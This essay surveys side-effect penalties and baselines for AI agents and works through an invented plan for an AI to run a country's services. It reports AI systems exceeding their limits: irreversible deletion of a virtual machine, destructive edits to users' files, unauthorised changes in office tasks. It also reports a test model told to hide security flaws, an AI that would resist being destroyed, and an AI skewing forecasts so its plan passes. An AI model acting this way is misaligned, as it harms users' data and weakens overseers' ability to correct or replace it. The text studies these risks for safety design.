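*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. People benefit only when they need the same things as the agent, such as an unbroken vase. If a robot carries the only hammer around all day, it keeps every option it had, but nobody else can drive in a nail.

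In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) instead reward an agent according to how well others will be able to do after it has finished. Three of the versions they offer differ in the same way as the sustainability rules. Suppose the three goals in the workshop example belong to three people, each given equal weight.

| What the agent tries to keep high | If it does nothing | If it rearranges the workshop |
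|---|---|---|
| The average | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| The average, with no credit for gains | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| The worst-off person's prospects | 5 | 0 |

Only the first version, a signed sum, favours rearranging the workshop. Under the second, a gain for the person who moves crates can't make up for a loss to the person who arranges flowers. However, the agent needs some estimate of other people's goals. Random goals were good enough for a robot keeping its own options open, but they may not include the one thing a particular person needs the hammer for.

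### Beyond small worlds

Researchers have since tested such penalties in larger environments, but not in anything like a society over several decades. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that attainable utility preservation also let agents avoid side effects without doing worse at their tasks in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

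Some newer work keeps the old designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise baseline with a penalty on losses only, the combination that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action. For surgery, the reference action might be a less invasive treatment. The designer can choose the reference action or take it from an existing policy, so someone still has to justify the baseline.

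Setting the weight of the penalty is a problem for all of these methods. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, scores each action that the agent is considering and also a cautious default action. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores, as in attainable utility preservation. After each choice, the weight changes:

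new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the choice did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the steps. If η is 0.3 and α is 0.05, a harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices therefore offset one harmful choice, so λ ends where it started when 5 per cent of choices do harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, even if someone picks the situations to be as difficult as possible. The proof requires that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish it from the other actions.

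The test used 300 real software problems. Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it was secretly told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The quickest fix was the default. Ten copies of a smaller model acted as overseers.

| Setting | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
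| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its safety targets well, but at a large loss in performance. With a target of 5 per cent, the agent solved only slightly more problems than it would have by always choosing the default. The method did better in a text adventure game, where a target of 15 per cent cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent of choices without lowering the score.

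This method improves on a fixed weight, and the tests are far more realistic than a gridworld. But λ rises only after harm has happened. One failure in twenty may be tolerable in software, which engineers can repair, but one failure is enough to lose a species. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also no longer measures options. The overseers can score anything, and an action they consider much better than the default gets as large a penalty as one they consider much worse.

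Designers can also make a penalty too dominant. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty and no reward for the task, and success fell to zero on every run. The paper calls this the inaction trap.

### Rules for agents that use real software

Companies now let language models delete files, send emails and run servers, so the concern has shifted from broken vases to damage to other people's data. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, during a test task.

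OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses a written rule for such cases instead of a formula. A model should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and make a backup before taking one that isn't. It should also stay within a scope agreed with the user, including how much money or data it may use, so the baseline depends partly on that agreement. A written rule can cover cases that no formula anticipates, but it doesn't let anyone calculate how much damage a task justifies.

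OpenAI has also trained a model to protect users' edits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes a user had made while the models were working. The company trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This is a real case of the sushi problem, since an agent that restores the files it started with will destroy the user's work. Like the concept of critical natural capital, OpenAI's solution protects a short list of things, so nobody has to count every possible state.

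*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the side effects of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Its baseline is what the user authorised, so an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series commits a violation if it cancels the whole series. The models completed 89.2 per cent of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent. When a request was ambiguous, they went ahead without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, despite instructions to ask. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Models with similar success rates can differ widely in side effects, and this finding matters more than the ranking because newer models have since replaced several of the 11.

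Authorisation is much easier to check than reachability, because a program can compare each change with a list. But the test counts only unauthorised changes, regardless of how much harm any change does. If a user with the right to delete a shared archive tells an agent to do so, the agent gets a perfect score, even though everyone who would have read the archive later has lost that option.

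## Writing a baseline for an AI that preserves options

Suppose an AI asks a government for permission to run the country's water, electricity, hospitals and pensions. Before agreeing, the government has to decide whether the plan would leave people with fewer options.

This case is invented, but such services are already starting to use AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cyber security agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists efficiency and lower costs among the possible gains for operators of critical infrastructure.

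Officials measure four capacities, set each at 100 today, and give each a weight for how much it matters.

| Capacity | Today | Under the AI's plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material output | 100 | 180 | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | 100 | 150 | 0.3 |
| People able to run the services without AI | 100 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Power of elected bodies to replace the AI | 100 | 70 | 0.1 |

The weighted total is 72 + 45 + 8 + 7 = 132.

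### One plan, six results

The plan passes a weak rule because the total rises by almost a third, but it fails a rule that protects each capacity. Under a mixed rule like Qasim's, the result depends on where the floors are set.

| Rule | Result | Does the plan pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total must not fall | Rises to 132 | Yes |
| The same, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 | Rises to 115 | Yes |
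| The same, with an elasticity of 0.5 | Falls to 94 | No |
| No capacity may fall | Skills fall by 60, power to replace the AI by 30 | No |
| Floors of 30 for skills and 60 for power | Both capacities stay above their floors | Yes |
| Floors of 50 for skills and 60 for power | Skills end 10 below their floor | No |

The second and third rows use the same constant-elasticity function that economists use for nature and other goods. Nobody has measured how well a hospital's output makes up for the loss of people who could run the hospital themselves, so a minister could defend any of the first three results.

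Different plans can also have the same weighted total. Suppose the AI offers a slower plan, in which staff keep practising and the government keeps other operators ready to step in. Output rises only to 160 and knowledge to 150, while skills fall to 70 and the power to replace the AI to 90. The total is again 132. A minister who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either plan, although the slower one leaves far more people able to take over.

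The baseline matters as much as the weights. If skills fall from 100 to 40, the loss is 60 measured against the starting level. If they would have fallen to 60 anyway because experienced staff are retiring, the loss measured against that trend is only 20. But the same number of people will be there to run the hospitals if the AI fails, whichever baseline is used.

### Adding up a person's goals

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can do just what people intend and still reduce their agency, roughly the worthwhile goals they will be able to choose and reach later. They first define agency as the sum of the values of a person's goals. They note that large gains in some goals could then "justify" the complete loss of others, which is the usual objection to weak sustainability. They therefore multiply the remaining value of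 any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, ζ.

The factor doesn't solve the problem they noticed. In the invented case, the two capacities that grow contribute 117 to the total, and what is left of the other two contributes 15 multiplied by ζ. If ζ is zero, the total is 117 and the plan still passes. If ζ is −2, the total is 87 and the plan fails. But if the AI destroyed both shrinking capacities completely, ζ would have nothing to multiply, so the total would be 117 again and a government using this formula would accept the plan.

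It would be better to penalize losses in proportion to their size. The plan's weighted gains are 47 and its weighted losses are 15, so it fails if losses count more than about 3.1 times as much as gains.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an AI whose only objective is human power, measured by how many goals each person can reach and how reliably. They require that no gain to one person can make up for some losses to another who started with equal power. A parameter sets how strict this requirement is. At a value of 2, if one person loses their last choice between two outcomes, no gain to three others in the same position can make up for it, but a large enough gain to four others can.

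That makes the design fairly strong between people but weak within one person's life, because the measure does not depend on which goals the person can reach. A citizen who can no longer vote the AI out, but gains an equally reliable choice of something else, has as much power as before by this measure.

The design also counts the AI's help as part of people's power. Heitzig and Potham show that such an AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because that would end its help for good. This is a serious flaw in an AI that runs essential services. To reduce people's dependence on it, they suggest making the AI plan as if it might start acting at random one day, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

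### Which capacities might be critical?

Some sustainability writers already want to protect more than nature. Goodland, in *Sustainability human social economic and environmental*, treats human, social, economic and environmental sustainability separately, and describes violence as a harm that societies suffer when they invest too little in social capital. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether anything else could replace each capacity in the plan and whether people could reverse its loss.

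Material output is a poor candidate for the baseline because a country can import goods and rebuild factories. *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories* adds, however, that the loss of produced capital is rarely irreversible unless people have also lost the knowledge that created it.

Knowledge may need protection even though it rises to 150 under the plan, because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, an AI may make discoveries that only it can understand. If 60 of the 150 points are of this kind, people are left with 90, less than they have today. The baseline could therefore protect knowledge that people can use without the AI. Manuals and designs are cheap to copy and store, so protecting at least this part wouldn't cost much.

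The skills to run services without AI are a stronger candidate, since people need them when the AI fails. A second AI from another supplier could cover some failures, but two systems trained in similar ways may share faults and fail together. It is less clear whether people could reverse the loss of these skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes lost skills as straightforward to restore in principle, because people can take up the old practice again. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations that remove an AI often expect the old abilities to return, then find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. Both are plausible, since retraining probably works while enough experienced people are left to teach, and becomes very slow once they have gone. Skills would then resemble a fish stock with a critical zone, which supports a floor well below 100.

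The strongest candidate is the power of elected bodies to replace the AI. More output cannot substitute for this power, because it gives people no way to dismiss a bad operator. Losing the power is also hard to reverse, because people would need the same power to regain it. While they keep it, they can order retraining, change suppliers or return a service to human staff, which helps make the other losses reversible.

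*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a country could lose this power without anyone seizing it. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, this reason weakens, even if elections continue. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and citizens take less part in politics. A country with a full oil fund may therefore have lost this power, which is not in any of the World Bank's five groups of assets.

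### A stock that shrinks when nobody uses it

A rule that an AI must leave a fishery alone may save the fishery, because fish often recover when people stop catching them. But skills decline when people stop using them, so a country will slowly lose its engineers if an AI leaves them alone while doing all their work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises her point: the more a system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it matters most. The best-known recent evidence is from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as one contested observational study, and notes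 that an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same kind of AI. Older and firmer evidence from pilots shows that automation leaves their manual control largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it. Nobody knows how large the effect would be among people who run a water system.

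*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors alongside an automated checker. A better checker makes human skill less useful on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less practice.

| | Errors found while the checker works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
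| More informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from a numerical illustration. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once, but for a hospital the first days may matter most.

Gan and Gan also show how to set a floor when retraining takes time. Suppose the country needs a skill level of 50 to maintain its services without the AI, people lose a tenth of their skill each year, and new training takes four years to have any effect. To have 50 left in the fourth year, the country must start with 50 / 0.9³, or about 69. The AI's first plan leaves 40, which is already below 50. The slower plan leaves 70, which is just enough.

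Keeping this reserve usually lowers output, because people who practise produce less than the AI would. In Gan and Gan's illustration, keeping the ability to find at least half of all errors during any failure adds nothing to costs with the weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one.

Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reactor operators also take a test every year. Tests are important because regulators can easily recommend practice and then fail to follow up. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, and three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots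 flew manually.

### When the AI supplies the forecasts and the prices

The AI itself could supply all the figures for the invented plan, and it may well know more about the services than anyone else. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly judge how actions affect human agency, because the effects will be too complex for people to work out. But an AI that wants its plan approved has the same incentive to predict decline as a developer who forecasts that a meadow will deteriorate. If it predicts that skills would have fallen to 45 without the plan, the measured loss is only 5.

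An ecologist can still count the plants in a shrinking meadow. But as people lose the skills to run a power grid, fewer of them can check the AI's reports about it, so the measurements become less reliable.

Prices cause a similar problem. As the AI improves, one more skilled engineer adds less on an ordinary day. An accountant who updates the weights every year will therefore lower the value of skills, and may put it at almost nothing just before the AI fails. A correct shadow price would account for the chance of failure, but someone has to estimate that chance. This can go wrong even if the AI is honest. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in its training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, particularly of how people behave.

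The forecast that skills will fall to 60 has other weaknesses. If they would fall because other ministries are also handing work to AI, the rule should cover those losses too instead of subtracting them. The forecast may also cause the decline it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make redundant, so publishing such a forecast may persuade young engineers to choose another career.

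A forecast can also be too gloomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for extending present trends while leaving out conflict and organised opposition, which could slow or reverse them. Engineers might strike, or voters might demand more training. The criticism of their scenario is fair and applies equally to a baseline of 60. The government would do better to fix the reference level before it sees the AI's proposal, and to have people with no stake in the plan measure it. It can still use a forecast to decide how much of the retraining the AI's owner should pay for.

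### When the AI changes what people want

People may not miss what they have lost, as Barry's example of the plastic trees showed. Nobody in that example set out to change anyone's tastes, and an AI that advises people every day can change their tastes by accident.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that all pay equally well in the long run. Random influences made the person's preferences drift, but over 10,000 choices all four options stayed in use. Then they added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed best and made it slightly more attractive, with a nudge one two-hundredth as strong as the random influences. The person ended up choosing a single option almost every time, even though the AI was truthful and knew exactly what the person valued. Making the AI rely on the person's original preferences slowed the narrowing but didn't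 stop it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could lower the value of any option did preserve the choices.

The simulation shows only that this could happen, since it has the feedback built in and leaves out friends, rivals and boredom, which could push the other way. That possibility is still a good reason not to judge the plan by a satisfaction survey ten years later, because people who no longer want to run their own services will report no loss.

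A baseline should not count every piece of advice that people follow as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, separates deference from disempowerment. Someone who lets an AI choose a train has lost nothing. Deference becomes disempowerment when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. This distinction is sensible, but it is harder to audit than a head count of engineers.

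### Self-government has no boiling point

Nobody can estimate a threshold for self-government the way biologists can for a fish stock. Kulveit and colleagues say that finding the thresholds beyond which people lose their influence is an open research question, and that many of the systems involved have no external reference point to measure against. They propose indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These could show a trend, but not how close a country is to the point of no return. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people may not notice the decline until they have already given up their authority.

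Even the 70 in the invented case is hard to interpret. Suppose it means that parliament could replace the AI within a year in 70 per cent of services. If electricity is not one of them, the figure greatly overstates parliament's power, because hospitals and water pumps need electricity.

A drafter who can't find the threshold can instead require regular demonstrations that people can still run services without the AI or replace it. Once a year, staff could run one region's services for a week without the AI, and every few years the government could move one service to another operator. If either exercise failed, the AI would be given no new tasks until people had passed it. The exercises would be expensive and sometimes unpleasant for patients and passengers. They also wouldn't locate the threshold, but a country that had just replaced its AI in one service would have good evidence that it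 could still replace it.

### The case for a weak rule

Protected lists can entrench the institutions that exist when someone writes them. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did in the industrial revolution, and few people now regret that loss. British landowners listing critical capacities in 1750 would probably have included their own control of Parliament. A list from 1900 might have protected lamplighters' skills, and one from 2026 might keep nurses busy with work that an AI does better, while patients wait. Output of 180 could also mean clinics and heating for people who have neither, so it is hard to dismiss Beckerman's charge that strong rules sacrifice the poor.

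The researcher Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks an AI that shares human aims could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent people, and that refusing to hand it control might be "a grave mistake". He also expects that people could deal with the problems of a gradual decline as they appear, with help from AI. He worries more about a few people ending up with most of the power than about everyone losing it.

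A weak rule has considerable advantages here because it lets people abandon jobs and institutions that are no longer useful, without requiring anyone to predict which ones those will be.

The best reply is to protect the power to revise the list. Under such a floor, voters could close a ministry, let the AI run every hospital or decide that a skill no longer matters, as long as later voters could reverse the decision. If the floor set a minimum that more people could come to share, it wouldn't have saved the aristocracy, because the lords' power passed to a wider public that could keep changing the rules. Handing the same power to an AI that nobody can remove would violate the floor. A floor for skills needn't preserve old jobs either. Gan and Gan point out that people can keep an ability through simulators and exercises without doing all the routine work that first taught them.

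This reply also answers much of Davidson's argument. People can deal with problems as they appear only if somebody notices them and can act, and the plan cuts these two abilities to 40 and 70 respectively. The country will have done some practice it didn't need if the AI is as good as he hopes, but it will still be able to change course if the AI isn't. And if Davidson is right that a few people may gather most of the power, a floor under the power of elected bodies is useful against them too.

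If voters may give up their power of revision, a single majority can bind everyone who comes after. Forbidding this entrenches at least the power itself. That seems justified, and a drafter can limit the entrenchment by making the AI's permission expire. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommended expiry for major treaties. Here the AI's authority to run the services could lapse every ten years unless an elected body renewed it, while the floors stayed in force. The vote would be a real choice only if enough people still knew how to run the water supply and the hospitals when the permission expired.
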